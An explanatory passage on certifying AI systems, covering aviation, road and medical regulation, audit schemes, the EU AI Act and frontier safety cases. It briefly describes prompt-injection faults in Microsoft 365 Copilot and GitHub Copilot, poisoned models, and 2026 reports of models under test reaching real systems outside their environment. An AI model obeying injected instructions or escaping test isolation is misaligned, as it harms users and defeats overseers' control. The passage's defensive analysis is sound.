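Evidence about attacks on products comes mainly from security researchers. Many of the faults they find get an identifier in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a fault in its 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers at Aim Security had shown that instructions hidden in an e-mail could make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the fault and said it had affected no customers. Another fault, CVE-2025-53773, allowed an injected instruction to change the settings of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot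 so that it ran commands without asking for approval. This removed the human check discussed in the previous section.

Attackers have also used public model libraries. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the Hugging Face platform whose files could run malicious code when a user loaded them. This code attacks the user's computer rather than changing the model's answers, and ordinary file scanners can look for it. In 2023 the firm Mithril Security demonstrated an attack that does change a model's answers. It altered an open language model to give a false answer about one historical fact and uploaded it under a name resembling the original publisher's.

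Detectors that use machine learning have failed in the field too. In 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber got malicious programs past the Cylance antivirus product by appending text taken from a video game. The same year, two researchers used scores that Proofpoint's e-mail filter exposed in message headers to build a copy of the filter, then used the copy to find wording that the real filter would accept (CVE-2019-20634). These cases show that the attacks work on commercial products, but they give little evidence of how often criminals use them.

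### What the databases count

The CVE list has one entry per fault, whether only the finder exploited it or thousands of criminals did, so it doesn't show how many attacks occurred. A general weakness, such as a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks, usually gets no entry, because the list is designed for specific faults in specific products. If a provider quietly fixes a hosted service, the public may never hear of the problem.

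The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm, largely from the press, so its totals partly reflect what journalists cover. MITRE's ATLAS collects case studies of attacks on AI systems, including researchers' exercises as well as real crimes. Both are useful to an assessor who needs a list of attacks to try. Neither can provide a rate of incidents per use, because nobody reports how often people used the affected systems. Ten successful prompt injections would add the same number of entries whether they occurred in a million e-mails or ten billion.

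Missing reports weaken a clean record in a way that can be calculated. If people notice and report only a share r of successful attacks, then n uses without a report limit the rate of successful attacks to about

3 / (r · n).

With a million uses and every attack reported, the limit is 0.0003%. If only one attack in a hundred is reported, the limit rises to 0.03%. For crashes that set off an airbag, r is probably close to 1, because the law requires a report and the damage is obvious. Data theft can go unnoticed because the original file stays in place, so r may be tiny, and nobody knows its value. Like the 3/n rule, the formula is also weak against attackers who choose their inputs.

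### What organisations defend against

Surveys suggest many organisations were poorly prepared for such attacks. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In a survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. An organisation that can't detect attacks may therefore underinvest in defences because it has no record of being attacked.

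Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and concluded that researchers often assume an attacker has more information than a real one would. This is a reason to record what an attacker could actually obtain in the attacker row of a certificate, but not to assume that the attacker doesn't know how the defence works. All three studies relied on what people said about their own organisations, and the 2020 interviews took place before companies began connecting language models to e-mail and files.

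### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026 several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test environment. Assessors therefore need evidence that a test environment is isolated. They should have someone check this before a test and monitor outside connections while the test runs.

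## Certification of learned components in aviation, road vehicles and medicine

Regulators in aviation, road transport and medicine usually have to decide on a product before it has an operating record. All three sectors had detailed safety rules long before machine learning, and have adapted those rules at very different speeds. US medical regulators have authorised more than a thousand devices with learned components, while aviation regulators are still assessing their first few systems.

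### How EASA's learning assurance works

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. Airborne software normally has to meet the DO-178C standard, which relies on traceability that neural networks lack. For a network, EASA instead wants evidence about how it learned, an approach it calls learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the main objectives of learning assurance. All three work for manufacturers that have to meet these objectives.

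Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The process has five main steps:

1. The company defines the operating domain, such as daylight, certain altitudes and weather, and aircraft between 500 metres and 3 kilometres away.
2. It derives data requirements from that domain, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and checks the collected images against them. It keeps separate datasets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
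3. It trains the network and records the whole process, so that an auditor can trace the delivered model to one dataset and one training run. The training software needs its own approval only if the company relies on it as evidence.
4. It tests the trained model on independent data, checks its resistance to noise and unusual conditions, and puts a number on how much worse it could perform on new inputs.
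5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, documents every change and shows that the conversion has not made the model worse. Any later change of hardware requires an analysis of which steps to repeat.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA reports that the W shape comes from a 2020 project with the Swiss company Daedalean.

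The number required in step 4 is the hardest part. If the test images are independent and come from the operating domain, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With n = 10,000 images, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. If the model makes no errors on them, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit of 0.03%. But a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the model could still make up to about 11 errors an hour. The rest of the system has to tolerate these errors, for example by combining several images before it alerts the pilot. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project on practical ways to meet objectives like this one. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the project and EASA managed it.

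### A formal study of a wear predictor

In 2023 EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a study of how mathematical proof could support learning assurance. Their example was a network that takes a series of sensor measurements from a mechanical component and estimates the component's remaining useful life, which maintenance staff could use to decide when to replace it.

Take f as the network and x₀ as one recorded set of measurements. A robustness property requires that small sensor errors change the estimate by no more than a set amount d:

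|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ d for every x within the permitted sensor error of x₀.

A monotonicity property requires that more damage never lengthens the estimate:

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) for every x that equals x₀ except that a damage indicator is higher, up to a set limit.

The second property is more useful to an assessor than most robustness claims about images, because it comes from what engineers know about wear. Neither property shows that the estimate is accurate, since a network that always predicts 100 hours satisfies both. Proofs like these can support step 4 but cannot replace tests on real components. Collins also turned the example into a public benchmark, so assessors can try their tools on it. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the tasks in the 2025 verification competition.

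### Levels of AI and levels of criticality

EASA uses two scales that are easy to confuse. Its AI levels describe how much the human user decides. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) defines four:

| Level | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to get information, analyse it or decide |
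| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The design assurance level (DAL) describes how bad a failure would be, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). A Level 1 advisory system can still have a high DAL if pilots would act on a wrong answer. At first, EASA will accept learned components only at DAL C or below, and only if they are trained on labelled examples, with training finished before the system enters service. A company can't avoid this limit by placing the network inside a larger system, because the network must meet all the requirements of its own level.

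These rules are not yet legally binding. The 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply it to an individual project by including it in that project's certification terms. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a special condition for small aeroplanes, refers applicants to an earlier edition of the concept paper. EASA (2026) took comments until August on a new edition that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

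EASA proposed its first formal AI rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported from a September 2026 conference that the agency had yet to answer the public comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

Manufacturers would also like an industry standard, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, has been writing one, designated ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention a published version. EUROCAE has scheduled companion documents on human factors and information security for the end of 2026, and further supporting material for June 2027.

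### What aviation regulators have approved

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications instead of writing general guidance first. Its best-documented case is a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot can ignore its advice, so it is only DAL D. Collins deliberately chose an undemanding function. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper. The issue paper settles the method of approval for this network but does not approve a product for sale.

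Certification of a more critical system, Daedalean's camera-based traffic detector (DAL C), has taken longer than planned. AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of that year. In October AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager later spoke of a possible approval early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September 2026 paper still describes AI assistance to aircrew as under exploration and names no approved product.

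Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* suggested another candidate for the first certified AI system, one that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of the runway. EASA approved such a system for an Embraer airliner in July 2026, but AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", which can be ordinary equations. Without further evidence, this approval should not count as certification of a learned component.

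Certification has moved faster for airport equipment. In January 2026 the software company SeeTrue (2026) announced European certification for a program that finds prohibited items in scans of hand luggage. The certificate covers two named scanner models. The announcement doesn't give a detection rate.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still found uncertainty in June 2026 about how to certify such systems with confidence, so I would not attribute the apparently slow progress on aircraft to excessive caution by regulators.

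That US report covers research done between September 2021 and September 2024, so some of its doubts may since have eased.

### Road vehicles

Car makers work with several overlapping standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. Developers have to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable ones for the learned component, though ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum accuracy. They also have to manage datasets through their own life cycle, analyse the causes of errors, write an argument that the component is safe enough and monitor it in use.

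UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that addresses hundreds of listed topics, such as unusual road users and sensor damage. Developers can omit some topics if they give a reason. The standard also requires independent assessment and continuing measurements that would reveal a false assumption. It lets the developer set the level of acceptable risk, so two conforming products can differ greatly in safety.

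Many countries also require type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. Its original version limited them to 60 km/h and to roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and a later amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. The authority examines the maker's safety concept and has the car tested on tracks and roads. In one required scenario, the car must avoid a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself.

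Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Drive Pilot uses neural networks to interpret camera images, but the regulation has no separate requirements for learned parts. The approval therefore provides evidence about the whole car but little about any one network.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles add an audit of the maker's safety management and reporting from vehicles in service. They give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle driving continuously. Makers therefore have to rely on simulation and argument before launch. The United States has no type approval. Makers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, which contain no test of how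 well an automated system drives.

### Medicine

Most medical devices that use machine learning reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which need not use machine learning. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

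The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in 2018 on unusually strong evidence. The device examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Its maker ran a prospective trial, with the plan fixed before data collection, on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The device detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded their preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the 95% confidence interval for detection extended below the target, to 81.8%. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinal damage and were photographed with one named camera.

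Few other devices had such a trial. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices. The summaries for 126 of them listed only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier, and those for the 54 high-risk devices listed no prospective studies. For 93 devices, the summary did not mention testing at more than one site. The confidential applications may contain more, but hospitals choosing a device cannot see them.

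US regulation of medical devices covers attack testing even less. The law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan for security faults and list the software components in them, and draft FDA guidance from January 2025 includes data poisoning and altered inputs among the threats to consider. No FDA rule sets a minimum accuracy under attack. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that someone could have a motive to alter medical images, because insurers pay according to the diagnosis.

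### Retraining under a plan agreed in advance

A manufacturer that retrains the model in a medical device may need a new FDA review each time. Since 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application. The plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

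For a retinal device, the plan might allow retraining for a second camera. The protocol would specify how to collect the new images, how to retrain, which patients to reserve for testing and what score the new version must reach. It would also specify how to inform users and restore the old version. A change that gives the device a new purpose, such as detecting glaucoma, would fall outside the plan.

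The plan resolves much of the conflict between certification and retraining, because the regulator approves the test instead of each new set of weights. Its weakness is that a maker that tests enough inadequate versions will probably get one through by luck. Reusing the same test data makes this worse, since developers gradually fit their choices to it. A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts and records the failures.

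### Assurance cases and the AMLAS method

An assurance case uses the structured argument of a safety case to support claims about any property. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. This is useful for a learned component because engineers have to explain why, for example, a score on 20,000 images supports a claim about people on a street.

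Researchers at the University of York published a method for building such cases in 2021, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each with a pattern for part of the argument:

1. Scoping identifies what the whole system needs from the learned component, and where.
2. Requirements assurance turns that need into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
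3. Data management shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Model learning justifies the choice of model and the way developers trained it.
5. Model verification tests the model on data that its developers have not used, and may add formal proof.
6. Deployment shows that the model still meets its requirements inside the real system, including when inputs fall outside its domain.

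Markus Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a complete, public safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The case covers only a simulated road, so it demonstrates the method but does not show that a real car would be safe.

### A short case for a pedestrian detector

In an example with invented numbers, a shuttle bus travels at up to 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. To stop from that speed, it needs 10 metres: 4.2 during a half-second delay and 5.8 while braking at 6 metres per second squared.

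| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector reports at least 99.9% of pedestrians in the shuttle's path before they are 10 metres away |
| Context | One fixed route in daylight; named camera and model version; pedestrians visible from 20 metres; nobody trying to fool the camera |
| Argument | The camera takes 12 images while the shuttle covers the distance from 20 to 10 metres. One detection is enough, and the detector misses a pedestrian in only 5% of images |
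| Evidence | Braking tests; results on 20,000 labelled images from the route; a check that the installed model gives the same answers as the tested one |
| Doubt | The detector may miss some pedestrians in all 12 images |

If misses were independent, the chance of 12 in a row would be 0.05^12, or about 2 in 10^16, and the claim would look almost certain. But a pedestrian the detector misses in one image probably looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so the detector is likely to miss them again. If it never recognises 1 in 200 pedestrians, perhaps those pushing bicycles or carrying large boxes, it misses 0.5% of pedestrians. That is five times the permitted rate but consistent with the measured miss rate of 5% of images, so the claim could be false even though all the evidence is true.

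In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings.

The shuttle's developers could fix their case by counting pedestrians instead of images. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent encounters with different people, all detected in time, would support the claim at 95% confidence. The case would still not cover anyone who deliberately wears a pattern that confuses the detector.

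### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

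Defenders of assurance cases reply that the bias comes from how people write and review them. The Nimrod review itself recommended making the cases shorter and more focused on risk rather than abolishing them. Later methods require writers to record doubts, called defeaters, and to answer each one with evidence or admit that it remains open. UL 4600's long list of topics similarly requires developers to address hazards they might prefer to overlook.

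These replies are reasonable, but there is little experimental evidence that they remove the bias. A developer who wants the shuttle approved also chooses which doubts to record. An independent reviewer with time and a reason to find faults is probably a better safeguard than any notation, and could easily challenge the calculation above once the argument is written down.

### What the approved systems have in common

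The best-documented systems are alike in several ways:

| System | Learned function | Where it may operate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins cruise-level adviser (method agreed) | Suggests an altitude | Defined flight conditions | The pilot decides |
| SeeTrue luggage screening | Finds prohibited items | Two named scanner models | An operator reviews alarms |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye damage | Adults without an earlier diagnosis, one camera | A specialist examines positive cases |
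| Drive Pilot | Interprets the road scene | Motorways, originally up to 60 km/h | The driver takes over or the car stops |

Each of these components does a narrow job that someone can score. Regulators also assess a fixed version, which does not keep learning from its users. The FAA's plan for AI explicitly separates "learned" systems, which the FAA will consider first, from "learning" ones. The change control plan relaxes this rule only by allowing a series of fixed versions.

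Most of the fallbacks in the table are weaker than they look, because they work only after an alarm or once someone recognises a problem. A pilot sees every suggested altitude and can reject a bad one. But SeeTrue promotes a workflow in which operators see an image only if the software raises an alarm, so nobody checks a bag if the software misses the knife in it. Similarly, a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may wait a year for the next screening. For such systems, the rate of missed cases matters more than whether a human is present, and buyers should insist on seeing that rate.

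Airport screening is also the only case in the table where the people the system is meant to catch normally try to deceive it. Its certificate should report how often testers who knew the software managed to hide an object from it. SeeTrue's announcement does not include this figure.

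## General AI certificates, security standards and audit laws

Recruitment software and factory inspection cameras have no regulator comparable to EASA or the FDA. Companies that sell them can buy a general AI certificate from a testing company, and some of these products will soon need an assessment under the EU's AI Act. The certificates vary widely in what they cover. Two companies can both advertise "certified AI" even though auditors tested one company's model and only the other's management procedures.

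### How TÜV Austria tests a model

The testing company TÜV Austria offers a certificate called TRUSTED AI. Its first white paper, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), sorted applications into four levels by the harm a failure could cause. At that time the company accepted only the lower two levels, in which any injury would be limited and temporary. According to the company's product page, *Solution*, the certificate is still restricted to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

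TÜV AUSTRIA estimates that certification takes three to four months. Auditors read the documentation, interview staff and inspect the model and its data. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year. Under the 2021 rules, any change to the model required a follow-up audit.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), from TÜV Austria and its research partners, describes a later version of the requirements. The developer must define the conditions in which the system will be used precisely enough for someone else to draw random samples from them. The developer must also derive minimum scores from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on fresh samples must then show that the model reaches those scores.

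How auditors draw the sample affects what a score means. Suppose a model checks camera images of metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red. On a random sample, a model that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores about 80%. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the model got at least 60% of the red parts right.

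In the white paper's example, a model must be at least 90% accurate, and it gets 94% of the test samples right. It fails if the test has 100 samples, because a model with a true accuracy of only 90% would get at least 94 right about 12% of the time. It passes with 188 correct out of 200, because the corresponding probability is 3.2%, below the usual limit of 5%. However, a model with a true accuracy of 94% has only about a 58% chance of passing the 200-sample test, so a developer with a good model should want a larger test.

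Schweighofer and colleagues recommend stricter limits when auditors test several requirements on the same data, because each test adds a chance of error. This seems unnecessary if a model has to pass every test, since a model that misses a requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it. Stricter limits make more sense when a developer can retrain the model and try again.

The scheme covers attacks in less depth. The developer has to analyse how someone could attack the model, including how to measure the size of a change to the input, and assess possible defences. Testers then have to run up-to-date attack algorithms against the model. There is no general pass mark, so it has to come from the risk analysis. Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse to future work. A buyer should ask which attacks the testers used and whether they adapted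 them to the model's defences.

Many of the faults auditors found were basic. Some developers had put images from the same video in both training and test data. Others had tested a product meant for all of Europe only on data from German-speaking countries, or had used image filters to imitate difficult conditions. Such mistakes can make a poor model look good, and an outsider can find them without new research.

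TÜV Austria issues the TRUSTED AI certificate to systems that meet its own requirements. The scheme is not accredited, meaning that no accreditation body has confirmed that the company is competent to run it, and the certificate does not count as an official assessment under the AI Act. In 2021 the company kept its auditors' detailed instructions confidential, so buyers could not see everything that counted as proof.

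### A Swiss scheme built from 38 documents

*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a separate scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. They derived a list of objectives from 38 documents, including international standards, EASA's guidance and EU law. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which can be a procedure, a document or a technical test. One objective is to define performance metrics. To meet it, the developer must choose suitable metrics, justify them and state the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data.

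| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Security | 5 | 17 |

Security accounts for only 17 of the 260 means of compliance, although the reliability part also covers altered inputs. The counts don't show how demanding each item is. A developer could use a poor metric and still meet the objective on metrics if the assessor accepted the justification for it.

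The technical part is more specific. Forster and colleagues evaluated 95 methods for assessing models and selected 50 for trials. They tried the scheme on a skin lesion classifier and a program that detects vehicles on construction sites. They acknowledge that fairness has no universally accepted metrics and that language models are hard to assess within a standard framework.

### What BSI and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

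The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. The table summarises them, based on Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, and adds ISO/IEC 42001, for which BSI already offered certification.

| Scheme | What assessors examine | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and datasets | Preparation for the AI Act's assessment, until BSI has the authority to carry it out |
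| Performance of language-model applications | The finished application, including the company's own data, prompts and filters | A report on measures such as correctness and toxicity |
| AI risk management | How the developer identifies and controls the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certificate for the organisation |

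BSI's mark belongs to the risk-management scheme, while customers whose applications undergo performance testing receive a report. Buyers could easily misread the mark as evidence of performance testing. The performance measures that Biometric Update lists don't include resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. An auditor might check that a named person is responsible for AI risks, that staff assess how a system could affect people, and that managers correct the problems they find. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy, so two certified companies can accept very different error rates.

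### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its technical duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that other EU laws regulate. Annex III lists others by use, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure and biometrics.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. In more detail:

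- The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must declare its accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup.
- If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.
- Security measures must address data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model, where appropriate.

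This is a sensible list of attacks, but Article 15 doesn't set a tolerable success rate for any of them. An assessor can easily check whether the instructions declare an accuracy figure, but needs a threshold from another source to decide whether that figure is "appropriate".

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

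Under the Act, providers assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider can still choose self-assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The CE mark on a recruitment program will therefore normally be based on the provider's own assessment, which is not certification in the sense used here.

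A notified body reviews the provider's technical documents and quality management, and can examine the training and test data. It can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the provider had planned the change and the original assessment covered it. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plan for medical devices.

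### Unfinished standards and the Ombudsman's request

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. A draft on quality management was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. Work on the standards was still under way in September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from TÜV Austria's joint venture TRUSTIFAI. The EU has moved the deadline for the Annex III requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

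Certifiers are also waiting for authority to assess systems under the Act. In March the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess biometric systems. According to Biometric Update, neither DEKRA nor BSI had announced its designation as a notified body when BSI launched its schemes. Anyone who buys an assessment now to prepare for the Act is relying partly on a guess about what the final standards will require.

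Even finished standards may not set thresholds. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) criticised the draft Act for demanding a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells such tests, but the criticism still applies to the final Article 15.

They also reject using a fixed set of test data for certification, because information about it would eventually end up in training. An assessor would need to draw fresh random samples after the developer has finished the model, which makes certification more expensive.

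The people who write the standards will therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the members it had identified on the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. Companies can afford to pay staff to attend years of technical meetings, but few charities or universities can.

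The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions, but her requests are not legally binding. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that one of her inquiries concerned how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the development of AI standards. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

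### ETSI's security principles and continuous audits

Another European standards body, ETSI, already has a standard for AI security, EN 304 223. It is based on a voluntary code of practice from the UK government and contains 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. It is not one of the standards the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC, so following it does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

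The table sorts the principles by the evidence an assessor would mainly need. ETSI does not divide them this way, and several could go in either row.

| Main evidence | Principles |
|---|---|
| The system, its files and its records | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate; install security updates; monitor behaviour; dispose of data and models properly |
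| People and procedures | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility; communicate with users |

An assessor can check a few of the standard's requirements exactly. For example, developers must publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model components they release. Developers must also test a model's security before release. An assessor can confirm that they did, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

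A certificate describes a system at one moment. ETSI's specification TS 104 008 addresses this limitation with a method called continuous auditing. The assessor or developer first turns each requirement into something measurable and chooses a threshold and a source of data. Software then collects the measurements repeatedly while the system is in use, and the results show whether it still conforms.

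Frequent testing also needs a rule for when failures should suspend a certificate. Suppose a good system has a 90% chance of passing each weekly test. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all 52 tests in a year is 0.9^52, or about 0.4%. Suspending the certificate after one failure would suspend almost every such system within a year, while a more lenient rule would take longer to catch a bad system. Continuous auditing seems well suited to finding a gradual loss of accuracy, but it will reveal little about new attacks unless the assessors keep adding those attacks to the tests.

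### The shortage of auditors

Wider certification would require many more competent assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Firms that provide independent assurance are a relatively small part of that market.

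The roadmap attributes assessors' difficulties to missing skills, limited access to information and a lack of standards. These problems make one another worse. A skilled assessor can't judge training data that a developer refuses to show, and without common standards a buyer can't tell a careful assessor from a cheap one. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so the plans in it may have changed.

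US states have addressed the problem through legislation on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the subject.

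Another Californian bill, AB 1405, concerns auditors. As introduced in 2025, it provides for a public register of AI auditors, who enrol with a state agency, and gives people a way to report misconduct. This would make bad auditors easier to spot, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor can find a backdoor or design an adaptive attack.

The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse a company from outside evaluation.

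The assurance an audit gives also depends heavily on the standard the auditors use. Auditors who check a company against its own safety framework can establish whether it kept its promises but not whether the promises were adequate, so a company with vague promises would pass more easily than one with strict promises. An audit law gives much stronger assurance if it also sets minimum contents for the framework and guarantees auditors access to the model.

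### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making a safety case before training continues. The timing is reasonable because a model can do damage before its release, as shown by the 2026 incidents in which models under test reached real systems. But a safety claim about a model still in training is harder to support than one about a finished product, because further training changes the model. A practical safety case would have to cover a limited stretch of training, such as a fixed amount of computing, and specify the test results that would stop the training.

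*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls around it would prevent one, it can be trusted despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Inability is the easiest of these to test. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how this could work for hacking. The developer lists ways someone could use the model to cause harm, then chooses tasks that test the skills needed. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it could not cause the harm either. This argument does not hold if the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Once a model can do the tasks, the developer needs a different argument.

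For a capable model, controls are the most promising basis for a safety case. An engineer can check whether any process in a training run can open an outside connection, using the methods described in the section on system design. Arguing that the model can be trusted would require claiming that it has no hidden objectives, and no current method can support that claim. A safety case that OpenAI both wrote and approved would not be certification, so the proposal's value depends heavily on who reviews the case and whether that person can stop the training.

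### Should independent bodies certify AI now?

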